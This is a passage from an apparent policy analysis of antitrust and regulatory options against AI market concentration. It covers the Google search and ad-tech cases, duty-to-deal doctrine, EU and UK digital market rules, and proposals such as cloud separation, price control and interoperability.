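The employment evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure. AI may have begun to reduce hiring for some first jobs, but these findings don't show the mass movement of displaced workers into other sectors that Athey and Scott Morton describe.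 Because they cover jobs and hiring, they also can't show what a higher AI price would do to real pay.

There is no data yet to test double harm itself, because AI prices have been falling and no monopolist has raised them. The models also leave out a lot. Athey and Scott Morton assume one supplier, identical firms, and a sector where AI never replaces workers. The country in their model exports nothing, so they don't explain how it earns the foreign currency to pay for its AI. Lehr and Restrepo chose their figure for the cost of AI partly to match the upper end of early productivity studies, and they exclude any risk from AI beyond its effect on jobs and prices. The models are therefore more useful for predicting which way prices and wages would move than how far.

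An antitrust agency could look for early signs of an AI monopoly by comparing the price of an AI task with the cost of running the AI and with the wage of the worker it replaces. Where suppliers compete, the price should follow the cost of computing. If computing got cheaper but the price stayed just below the local wage, and was higher in countries where the same work paid more, that would suggest market power. The agency would need to see companies' contracts, because a published price per token leaves out any access fee.

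## Checking what antitrust law can reach

An agency that found such signs of an AI monopoly would still have to show that the supplier had broken a law. The main candidates are section 2 of the Sherman Act and section 7 of the Clayton Act in the United States, and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

### What each law requires

The US Supreme Court set out the elements of monopolization in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a case about a company with 87 percent of the market for monitored fire and burglar alarms. The government must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by means other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

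Section 2 also prohibits attempts to monopolize. A firm without a monopoly can break the law if it uses improper means, intends to gain one and has a dangerous probability of succeeding. Courts seldom find that probability when a firm has well under half the market, so an attempt case against Anthropic, which has an estimated 40 percent of model sales to businesses, would be difficult.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the government has to prove only that harm is likely, and the buyer doesn't need to be a monopolist. Congress passed the law in 1914 to stop monopolies before they formed.

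Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. Like section 2, it requires both power and bad conduct, but it defines each more broadly. EU courts presume that a firm with half the market is dominant, and they have found dominance at about 40 percent. Abuse includes charging unfair prices as well as shutting out rivals. The European Commission can find a violation and impose a fine itself, subject to appeal, whereas the Justice Department has to persuade a judge first.

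### The narrow duty to deal with rivals

American law rarely makes a company help its competitors. Slawson traces the main exception to *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The company ended the joint pass and then refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets. It also refused vouchers that Highlands gave its customers, though it could have redeemed them for their full cash value. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because a jury could reasonably conclude that the company was giving up money to weaken a smaller rival.

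In *Trinko* (2004), the Court declined to extend that exception. A customer of one of Verizon's rivals complained that Verizon gave competing phone companies poor access to its network. Verizon sold them that access only because a telecommunications statute required it. The Court reasoned that companies have less reason to build something if they must share it, and that judges are poorly placed to set the terms of sharing. It put *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability.

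The judge in the FTC's case against Facebook later condensed these decisions into a three-part test. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit, before stopping. It must still sell the product to similar customers. And stopping must sacrifice short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. Slawson points to a "demanding gloss" on this last part, under which predation must be the "only conceivable rationale" for the refusal. This is hard to show because almost any company can offer another rationale.

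The worry about investment applies to AI, since a lab that expected to share a billion-dollar model on a court's terms might not train it. It applies less well to a model that the lab already sells access to for thousands of businesses. A judge could then order the lab to offer one more customer the same terms as the rest, without setting a price.

### Four cases

| Case | What the US government could prove | Where its case is weakest | Does EU law differ? |
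|---|---|---|---|
| A firm buys exclusive default placement for its assistant | Exclusionary conduct, if the deal covers enough phones | Monopoly power | Somewhat, because dominance is easier to prove |
| A dominant chip company buys a key open-source hub | An acquisition, with no need to prove monopoly | Likely harm, if rivals keep access | Yes, sales thresholds may prevent advance review |
| A lab withholds its best model and competes with its customers | Possibly monopoly power | Exclusionary conduct | Yes, squeezing customers' margins can be an abuse |
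| A lab grows very large by merit alone | Monopoly power | Exclusionary conduct | Only if the lab charges unfair prices |

The default deal resembles the search contracts that got Google into legal trouble, which covered about half of American searches. But no court has found a monopoly in AI assistants. The government would probably have to use section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, unless the deal also protected a monopoly in another market, such as Google's in search. Courts usually require an exclusive deal to close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market. If phones accounted for 60 percent of assistant use and the deal covered half of all phones, it would close off 30 percent at most, because some of those users would install a different assistant anyway.

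A challenge to a purchase of the open-source hub, such as Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, would depend heavily on how far a judge trusted the buyer's promises. In 2023, a judge declined to halt Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision, partly because Microsoft had agreed to keep *Call of Duty* on a rival's consoles. A promise about one game is easier to check than a promise to support a competitor's chips equally well. In Europe, the purchase could still be challenged even if the hub's sales were too low for a merger review. The EU's highest court ruled in *Towercast* (2023) that a dominant company's purchase of a rival can be an abuse even without a prior review. But the purchase must substantially hamper competition, and the case involved direct competitors, which a chip company and a website for sharing models mostly are not.

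A claim against a lab that has never sold its best model fails the American test at the start, because the lab has no earlier dealings to break off. A claim over OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor comes closer to passing, because OpenAI had sold Cursor its models and still sells them to others. But OpenAI said it stopped because it distrusted Cursor's new owner, and that reason would probably defeat the claim even if someone first proved that OpenAI had monopoly power.

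The lab could also keep selling its model to app makers but set prices that leave them no profit. Suppose it charges them $80 for the model, they spend another $20 turning it into a coding service, and the lab sells its own service for $90. An app maker as efficient as the lab would lose $10 on every customer if it matched that price. Under the Supreme Court's *linkLine* decision (2009), this is lawful if the lab had no duty to deal with the app makers and its $90 price covers its own costs. In the EU, a dominant firm that does the same thing may be abusing its position.

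EU law on outright refusals to supply a rival is closer to American law than its reputation suggests. The rival must normally show that it can't do without the input, which is hard when other firms sell models nearly as good. But in February 2025, the EU's highest court relaxed that rule for platforms that a company built for outsiders to use. The case concerned Google's refusal to allow an app for charging electric cars on Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The same reasoning might cover a model that a lab offers to all developers, though probably not one it has always kept for its own use.

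Like American law, EU law doesn't punish a lab for its size if it won on merit. A dominant lab could face a complaint in the EU that its prices are unfair, but proving this would require working out a fair price for a service whose price has been halving every year. The Commission has rarely brought such cases, even for products much easier to price.

### Google's search and advertising cases

The Justice Department won two monopolization cases against Google while generative AI was growing rapidly. They are the best recent guide to how long such cases take and what they achieve.

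| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | October 20, 2020 | January 24, 2023 |
| Trial on liability | September to November 2023 | September 2024 |
| Ruling that Google broke the law | August 5, 2024 | April 17, 2025 |
| Ruling on remedies | September 2, 2025 | September 2, 2026 |
| Time from complaint to remedy | 4 years, 10 months | 3 years, 7 months |
| Remedy sought | Sale of Chrome, and possibly Android | Sale of the ad exchange and the publisher ad server |
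| Term of the remedy | 6 years | 6 years |

In the search case, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. The contracts did not always forbid these companies to carry rival search engines. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that the government argued the contracts were effectively exclusive because they so strongly discouraged carrying rivals. Judge Amit Mehta agreed, and found that the contracts had deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve.

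AI barely came up at the 2023 trial. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) notes that no witness there called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. By then the case was partly about whether Google would extend its dominance from search to chatbots. Google argued that AI was already highly competitive and that restrictions would hold it back.

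Mehta applied the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app and Google Assistant as well as to search. Google can't make phone makers carry Gemini to get its app store, or stop them from carrying a rival's assistant. It must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which can include companies that make AI products, and sell them search results while they build their own systems.

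But Google can still pay for default placement, as long as it doesn't tie the payments to a commitment of more than a year. Mehta feared that a ban would hurt the companies that receive the money and cripple some of them. He also refused to make Google report its investments to the government, a requirement that could have covered stakes in AI firms such as Anthropic.

The judge rejected the sale of Chrome because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints, and wrote that the government had "overreached" in asking for it. He admitted he had no expertise in AI engineering and called predicting the future "Not exactly a judge's forte". That December, the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued a further opinion, 95 pages long, to settle the wording of the judgment.

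The advertising case concerned the systems that sell space on websites. Google owned both the software that publishers use to offer the space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it, and Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally tied the two together. These products were therefore linked to the violation much more directly than Chrome was, but Brinkema also refused to order a sale. She called it "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead let competing exchanges work with its publisher software on the same terms as its own exchange.

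Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, sets out and mostly disputes Brinkema's reasons for not ordering a sale of the exchange. Brinkema thought that separating the systems would be complicated, that rules on conduct could do the same job, and that courts don't usually order sales in tying cases. She also noted that no buyer had committed to the exchange. Montoya replies that interested companies did testify, and that nobody commits to such a purchase before inspecting the business. Brinkema also limited the remedy because she thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising, whereas Mehta had treated AI as a reason to widen one.

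Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic, blames the government more than the judges. He told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup*, that the government brought too little engineering evidence to answer Google's claim that separation was nearly impossible. He asks why splitting up some of Google's own software should take so long when the company advertises Gemini as excellent at rewriting software. The question is fair, though rewriting code is only part of the job. Google estimates that the exchange handles 55 million requests per second, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), and publishers lose money whenever it fails.

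European officials looked at the same conduct and disagreed with Brinkema. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the problem.

Both American cases could still change on appeal. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument in the search case: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The states want a ban on payments for default status because, they say, Google can otherwise buy future defaults with what it gained illegally, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the complaint.

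Google has also appealed in the advertising case. Publishers suing it for damages in New York want their trial to go ahead despite the appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The Justice Department praised Brinkema's remedy in September but did not rule out challenging her refusal to order a sale. The agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up a large technology company, including the FTC's case against Meta, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

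### Slow cases in a fast market

The search case took 58 months from complaint to remedy. If the cost of reaching a given AI capability halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, it falls about 150-fold in that time. A model that cost $1 billion to train when the government sued would cost less than $7 million to match by the time the judge ordered a remedy. A case about one lab's hold on a particular level of capability would probably be pointless by then.

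Google's hold on search lasted much longer than that. Mehta found in 2025 that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and no new competitor had entered, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two years after the complaint. Slow enforcement can still be worthwhile against lasting power, which in AI probably comes more from phone operating systems, chips and long contracts than from the models themselves.

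A judge in a slow case can also cover products that appeared after the case began, as Mehta did when he extended his order to Gemini, but only if they are visible by the time of the remedy. But the order lasts six years, so terms written for the chatbots of 2025 will still be in force in 2031, when people may access AI in a quite different way.

A lawsuit may also restrain a company before anyone wins. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, calls the two refusals to break up Google cowardice, but he tells Hendrix that the litigation kept Google from making a series of disruptive takeovers. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows which companies Google would have bought. Investors don't seem to think the search remedy hurt Google much. Alphabet's shares rose 45 percent in the year after it, although enthusiasm for AI explains at least some of that.

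Antitrust agencies also have faster tools. An agency can ask a court to stop a merger before it closes, and Italy's competition authority suspended Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp about two months after Meta announced it. Such orders come before a full investigation, so they are riskier for everyone. In a fast-moving market, wrongly blocking a change for two years may do as much damage as wrongly allowing it.

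### How American enforcers describe AI

Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division when Mehta issued his remedy, praised its order to share data a few weeks later in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*. She said antitrust enforcers should look for exclusion at every layer of the AI stack. She worried especially about data, because public text is finite and companies may buy others to get private data or keep it from rivals. She also warned that a monopolist might cite privacy as a pretext for refusing access.

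Slater called regulation a sledgehammer and antitrust a scalpel, since antitrust targets particular companies for particular illegal acts. She added that timely enforcement can make broad regulation unnecessary. She is right that antitrust is more precise, but the Google cases make it harder to believe that enforcement will come soon enough to replace regulation.

Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, was more optimistic in June 2025. In *Antitrust and AI*, Holyoak (2025) called the field "a competition enthusiast's paradise" and said that a firm that wins by out-competing its rivals is "great". She also expected high costs and network effects to leave only a few large model makers once investors tired of losses. She told enforcers to watch for the "open early/closed late" strategy, which Stucke and Ezrachi compare to a Venus flytrap. Under *Trinko*, though, the closing might well be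 legal, so an agency that saw it happen might have no case to bring.

Holyoak also recognized that defining a market would be hard. A single model may compete with search engines, photo editors, therapists and lawyers, while supplying software to many of the same businesses. She said enforcers have little experience with a product that is both an input to almost every firm and a potential rival to it.

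Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026) reports that Slater resigned in February 2026 after the White House asked her to, and that her departure raised concerns that the administration would go easier on the biggest companies. Omeed Assefi became acting head of the division. The FTC's chair is Andrew Ferguson, who had urged readers to be skeptical of part of the agency's study of AI partnerships. The Washington Examiner reports that officials and their allies call the administration's approach "MAGA antitrust". Since leaving office, Slater has sounded more worried. Bologa quotes her saying that the AI stack could in theory raise "nearly every classic antitrust issue" at once, such as a dominant cloud provider favoring its own AI products.

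CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC's demands to the two companies concern possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, but here it is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It could find that a company, even a tiny start-up, misled the public about its safeguards without asking whether the company had any market power.

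### What stays out of reach

The largest gap in antitrust's reach is size won by merit, at least for anyone who objects to concentrated power itself. The gap may be smaller in practice, because few companies become dominant without signing a contract or buying a competitor along the way. Google, for example, had an excellent search engine but also broke the law. But if a frontier firm avoided such deals, American antitrust law could not reach it at any size.

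Internal deployment is even harder for antitrust law to reach, because the lab has no customers to overcharge and has not cut off any buyer. A court could follow the Alcoa case and count the lab's in-house work toward its market share, but that would help prove market power, not bad conduct. If the lab used its profits to buy companies in other industries, an agency could review each purchase. The agency could do little if the lab entered those industries by itself, because antitrust law normally treats such entry as good for competition.

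Antitrust law also largely doesn't cover political influence. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign to win laws against their competitors in trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover attempts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to hurt a rival. Frontier firms can therefore lobby together for rules that suit them. Because this protection rests partly on the constitutional right to petition the government, Congress could not easily remove it.

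Finally, companies may act alike without agreeing to. Suppose one lab stops renting out its strongest models, and two others notice and do the same. App makers are as badly off as if the labs had conspired, but section 1 requires an agreement. The FTC once used its broader powers against four makers of a gasoline additive whose similar pricing practices seemed to weaken competition. It lost on appeal in 1984 because it had shown neither an agreement nor any other oppressive conduct. EU law can in principle treat several firms as collectively dominant, though the Commission has seldom relied on this.

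### Whether courts or Congress could change the law

Neo-Brandeisians can reply that most of these limits come from judges. The Sherman Act's ban on monopolizing is a single sentence that doesn't mention consumer prices, superior products or a duty to deal, and courts have read it in very different ways. In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand faulted the company for repeatedly adding capacity ahead of demand, which many judges today would consider legitimate competition. In 1966, the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5 percent of the market. About a decade later, the courts began moving toward the consumer welfare standard, though Congress had not rewritten the law.

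So the law could change again, but probably slowly, since a new reading of section 2 has to come from appeals of cases that already take years, and the Supreme Court has given little sign of wanting one. An official who brings a case hoping for a new reading may also lose and leave a precedent that makes the next case harder to win.

Congress could act more directly by amending the Sherman Act and adopting "compute neutrality", as Slawson proposes. This rule would require a company that owns both a cloud and an AI lab to run the cloud as if its only aim were to profit from renting out computers. A regulator could then ask whether an independent cloud company would have refused the same customer, instead of looking for a predatory motive. But a cloud company that is short of chips has to turn somebody away, and it might have good reasons to serve its own lab first.

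Congress has closed a gap in antitrust law before. The original section 7 of the Clayton Act covered purchases of a competitor's shares but not its assets, so companies bought the competitor's factories instead. Microsoft and Nvidia have done something similar by hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the company. Congress extended section 7 to asset purchases in 1950, 36 years after it passed the act.

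## Choosing rules that do not wait for a violation

A known gap in the law stayed open for thirty-six years. Rather than depend on lawsuits and later repairs to the law, many antimonopoly scholars prefer ex ante rules, which tell a cloud company or model maker in advance what it must do. Narechania and Sitaraman have drawn up a detailed list of such rules for AI, which they want to use alongside antitrust.

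### The argument for acting early

A lawsuit binds only the company that loses it. If three cloud companies all favored their own models, the government would have to bring three cases. Customers could sue instead, but a company like Replit would be suing a supplier it needs every day. A rule covers all three companies at once, and an agency can revise it more easily than a court can revise a precedent.

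Critics say AI changes too fast for rules set in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry doesn't. Their answer is good for chips and cloud computing, where the same few companies have led for years, but weaker for models, where the lead has changed hands several times within a year.

Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about what happens if regulators wait. In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling new technology: early on, nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time regulators know more, the industry has become powerful enough to block them. Narechania and Sitaraman would act early but leave alone what they are unsure about. For example, they don't know whether a company that combines chips and clouds serves its customers better, so they wouldn't split those layers yet, but they would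 still consider rules on fair treatment.

### Separation and limits on ownership

A railroad that also owned coal mines could give its own coal the best cars and rates. The Hepburn Act of 1906 therefore barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a similar structural separation between cloud computing and the layers that run on it. Amazon could rent out computers but couldn't sell models or apps, so it would have no AI products of its own to favor. A regulator would only need to check which businesses a company is in, and that is much easier than checking how it treats each customer.

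Separation might do the most harm at Google, which designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, and may do each better because it does all three. Separation can also raise prices. If a cloud company and a model maker both have market power, each adds its own markup, whereas a combined company adds only one.

Companies can also get many of the benefits of ownership in other ways. In 1909, the Supreme Court decided that the Hepburn Act didn't stop a railroad from carrying coal for a mining company whose shares it held. Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies, yet until January 2025 their contract made Microsoft the only cloud provider for OpenAI. A separation rule would have to cover such contracts as well as ownership.

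A milder rule would let a cloud company own a small part of a model maker. The limit could follow American banking law, under which a company that owns a bank can generally hold no more than 5 percent of the voting shares of an ordinary business. If Microsoft owned 5 percent of OpenAI instead of 27 percent, it would lose only $5 through its stake for every $100 in profit it took from OpenAI, so it would compete harder.

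A 5 percent limit on each cloud company's stake would hurt young companies most. A February 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so it could have raised $19 billion by selling a 5 percent stake. A start-up worth $1 billion could raise only $50 million from each cloud company, which doesn't buy much computing. Amazon and Google reportedly took nonvoting shares in Anthropic, so a limit on voting shares would not have applied to their stakes.

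### Equal treatment and price control

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company stay in several businesses if it treats outside customers the same as its own divisions. Regulators once made railroads and telephone companies publish their prices and charge everyone the published rate. Narechania and Sitaraman think similar duties could apply to chips while they are scarce, and to cloud services, commercial data and models. Under such a rule, OpenAI might still have been allowed to stop supplying Cursor, but it would have had to convince a regulator that distrust was its real reason.

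Requiring equal prices isn't enough to protect rival labs. Suppose a company that owns both a cloud and an AI lab raises its price for computing from $2 an hour to $4. Its own lab pays the extra $2 to its parent company, so the group loses nothing, but a rival lab loses the extra $2 to another company. Sitaraman and Narechania warn that a company could charge prohibitive prices to escape its duty to serve everyone. Regulators have sometimes responded by setting the price at a level that gives the company a reasonable return on its investment.

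A fair price for a model would quickly be out of date. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in January 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August. A regulator that spent that time working out a fair price for o3 would have finished after most customers had lost interest in it. An hour of computing changes less, so its price is easier to control. But if price control guarantees a company a return on its investment, the company has a reason to build more than it needs. Athey and Scott Morton also found that a cap on one fee can move the profit to another.

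A company can also obey the rule on price while giving rivals slower service or later access to new features. Regulators would depend on customers to report this, and customers may be afraid to do so. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider separation easier to enforce.

### Making it easier to leave

Telephone companies once had to connect calls to each other's networks, so a new company's customers could reach everyone from the first day. Later rules let people keep their numbers when they changed companies. Similar interoperability rules for cloud companies could let a developer train a model on one company's computers and run it on another's. If model makers accepted requests in a common format, developers could switch an app to a different model with little reprogramming.

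A drawback of standards is that they usually cover only what all the products can already do. A model maker with a new feature would have to wait for the standard to include it, or offer it separately. It could also deliberately keep its best features outside the standard so that customers who relied on them couldn't leave. An engineer might struggle to tell whether a feature was outside the standard because it was new or because the company wanted to lock customers in.

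Narechania and Sitaraman also raise the possibility of requiring competitors to share what they learn from users through federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and shares the changes to the model instead of the data. This would help smaller companies if user data is a large advantage, but Goldstein and Salib think user data has lost most of its value. Mandatory sharing could also weaken a company's incentive to collect good data, since its competitors would get part of the benefit.

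### Public computing, cooperatives and licenses

The US Postal Service delivers parcels in competition with private carriers. A public option for AI would work the same way. The government would rent out computers or a model at a set price, and customers could switch to the public service if private companies charged too much.

A public cloud would need enough capacity to take customers from private ones. If private clouds charged $4 an hour and a public one charged $2.50 but had room for only 2 percent of the market, the other 98 percent would still pay $4. The four largest builders of data centers expected to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026, and matching even 2 percent of that would cost $14 billion a year. The government could provide a public model much more cheaply by adapting an open-weight one, but it would still need computers to run it.

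The big cloud companies could also end up supplying the public option. A plan for a National AI Research Resource, meant to give American researchers computing access, listed commercial clouds among its possible sources. Narechania and Sitaraman object that this would send public money to the companies whose power the plan should reduce. They raise a similar question about the $52.7 billion Congress committed to semiconductors in 2022. The program aimed for at least two large clusters of chip factories in the United States but didn't require different companies to run them.

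Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public lab could compete at the frontier, where engineers have reportedly received offers of $100 million. They expect that public money would mostly replace private investment. They would support a state-run project with a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue. Research computing fits that description better than another general chatbot does.

Cooperative control of monopolies has a long history. In the early 19th century, American legislatures gave some turnpikes, canals and banks a monopoly but limited the votes of large shareholders, which left more control with the customers who owned shares. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and the government, or a model governed by its users. Goldstein and Salib reply that frontier firms spend all their profits on research, so a cooperative would have nothing to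 pay out unless it did less research. That is a good objection to sharing profits now, but users might also want a vote on how the company behaves.

Sitaraman and Narechania's policy brief also covers licensing. Cloud companies might have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and model makers might need approval before entering the market. A licensing agency could set conditions on price and access. But licenses also keep newcomers out, and established companies would gain from strict requirements that only they could afford to meet.

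### Europe and Britain

The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes many duties of this kind. The European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, and the company must then follow a list of rules. Officials don't have to prove harm or define a market in court. A company normally qualifies if it either is worth at least €75 billion or has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU sales, and if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

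The Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing, but the two largest clouds, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, don't meet its numerical tests for gatekeepers. The Commission can still designate them after an investigation, which it opened in November 2025. In June 2026, it took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). It found that customers are locked in and that AI tools have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud, according to the Chinese news outlet 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*.

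*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a draft decision. On December 6, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designations were coming, but the Commission still hadn't made them. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. A December decision would put the deadline in June 2027, about 19 months after the investigation began. That is much faster than the Google search case, which took 58 months from complaint to remedy, though Amazon and Microsoft could still dispute the designation or what it requires.

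Many of the act's duties were written with consumer platforms in mind. In November 2025, the Commission also began to study whether those duties suit cloud computing, and it could update them afterwards. From January 12, 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, will stop cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers.

Chatbots fit the Digital Markets Act less neatly because it lists search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, but has no category for AI models or general chatbots. OpenAI is large enough for the Act to apply, having reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. To cover ChatGPT, the Commission would have to treat it as a search engine or a virtual assistant, or seek new legislation to add a category. The Commission can already reach AI assistants indirectly by regulating phones, as it did in its April 2026 draft measures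 for Android.

Britain sets duties for each company instead of applying one list to all. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company strategic market status if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. In October 2025, the CMA gave this status to Google in search and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search decision covers Google's AI-written summaries but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry recommended that the agency consider the same status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

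If Anthropic's revenue continued at its 2026 pace for a year, it would exceed £25 billion, one of the minimums Britain sets for strategic market status. The CMA would not have to wait for a violation, but it would still have to show that Anthropic's power was entrenched. That requires judging whether a model maker's lead will last, which is hard.

### Rules for agents

Sally Hubbard's proposal for the Open Markets Institute is that an agent should work for its user or reveal that it works for a company. This could lead to two different rules. A duty of loyalty might forbid an agent that books hotels to take commissions from them, while a disclosure rule would allow the commissions as long as the user knew about them.

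Disclosure is cheaper for companies, but people might ignore the notice, as they ignore most notices online. A ban on commissions would protect them better but could make free-to-use agents harder to fund. A company could evade the ban if hotels rewarded it in other ways, such as advertising on its other services. Regulators could send an agent thousands of similar requests and check whether it favored hotels that did business with its owner.

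Neither rule would help someone locked in to an agent. A law requiring companies to let people take their data elsewhere, as France's competition authority has urged, would have to specify a useful format. Otherwise, a company might hand over a file that no other agent could use.

### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib think that even if AI became a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They rely on a theory by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In it, companies invest in new products because success brings high profits until somebody invents something better. Too much competition removes those profits before the inventor recovers the cost, while too little gives the leader less reason to improve.

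Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to train a model and earns $250 million a month from it, after running costs, until followers match it. If they take two months, the lab loses $500 million. If they take six months, it gains $500 million. If they never catch up, it can keep earning that money without training a better model. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the AI market may be close to the best point between these extremes, with a few firms at the frontier and cheap followers some months behind. But they don't measure where that point is, so their argument supports some market power without showing that the present amount is right.

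Goldstein and Salib most oppose utility-style rules that manage a monopoly's price and quality. Those rules suit a product that everyone understands, like electricity. With AI, even leading experts disagree about what will work next, so Goldstein and Salib want many companies to make large bets and expect most to fail. They also note that antimonopoly tools can conflict, since a public option adds a competitor while utility rules may leave one company dominant.

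Narechania and Sitaraman reply that while regulators wait, more businesses build their products on a particular cloud or model each year, and leaving gets more expensive. They also argue that rules at one layer can increase innovation at the next. For example, American rules that kept internet carriers from favoring their own services helped many independent online businesses grow.

But early rules can become hard to remove too. Trucks began to erode the railroads' advantage in the 1920s, yet Congress didn't lift most controls on rail prices until 1980. A rule that expired after five years unless regulators renewed it would reduce this danger, though the industry could lobby against each renewal.

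Much of the disagreement disappears when the layers are considered separately. Goldstein and Salib discuss only the market for models, and they accept that chips and clouds look more concentrated. Their objection to price controls on models is convincing while prices are falling and competitors are close behind the leaders, but it gives little reason to delay rules that make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider.

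The end of European switching charges will provide some evidence about what keeps customers from changing cloud providers. If many customers move to cheaper providers in 2027, the fees were an important barrier. If few move despite large price differences, the problem is probably technical, and interoperability rules would be more useful. For models, regulators could watch whether apps that lose a supplier keep their customers, and whether a leader can still charge far more than its followers a year after they match its model. Cursor's break with OpenAI is a useful but imperfect case, because Cursor's owner also makes the Grok models.

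A fall in investment after new rules took effect would be evidence for waiting for a violation before intervening. If the Commission designated AWS and Azure but not Google's cloud, officials could compare what the three companies spent in Europe afterwards. The comparison would need several years of data because Google might gain customers from the other two for reasons unrelated to the rules.

### Access to AI labor and control over it

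Most of these tools affect who can use AI and on what terms. They do much less about a lab that keeps its best model for its own staff. Separation would split the lab from an owner that runs a cloud business, but the lab would still choose what the model did. Interoperability helps customers switch providers, but a model used only in-house has no customers. Public computing would give other people more AI labor, but no say over how the lab uses its own.

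Equal treatment comes closer, because if regulators counted the lab's own staff as a customer, outsiders would get the best model at the same time as the staff. Outsiders would still have no say in how the lab used the model, and the lab might have good reasons not to release it. A cooperative's members would have a say, but a bookkeeper who lost her job to the model might not be a member, and the members might be happy with cheaper bookkeeping. None of these tools stops companies from lobbying. Price control could even encourage it, because a company has much to gain from influencing the agency that sets its prices.

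Other measures would be needed for that. Frontier firms could disclose how much computing they use for themselves and on what kinds of projects. Corporate governance duties could require several people, including some from outside the company, to approve a major new use of computing. Public inspectors could check that the company had told the truth, and legislators could limit political spending or require companies to report it. Taxes on profits or capital could support displaced workers, although they would raise little from firms with thin margins. Goldstein and Salib also favor more public governance of AI companies' decisions and a wide distribution of the gains, but they expect ordinary regulation and taxation to achieve this better than new forms of ownership.

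| Tool | Exclusion | High prices | Displaced workers | Unchecked internal use | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation and ownership limits | Strong against favoritism | Mixed, since markups can add up | No direct help | Little effect | Smaller companies, which can still lobby together |
| Equal treatment | Strong if regulators can detect poor service | Weak without price control | No direct help | Some effect if it covers unreleased models | Little effect |
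| Price control | Helps if high prices shut rivals out | Strong for computing, weak for fast-changing models | Helps them as buyers | No effect | May increase lobbying |
| Interoperability | Helps customers leave | Some effect through competition | Helps them as buyers | No effect | Little effect |
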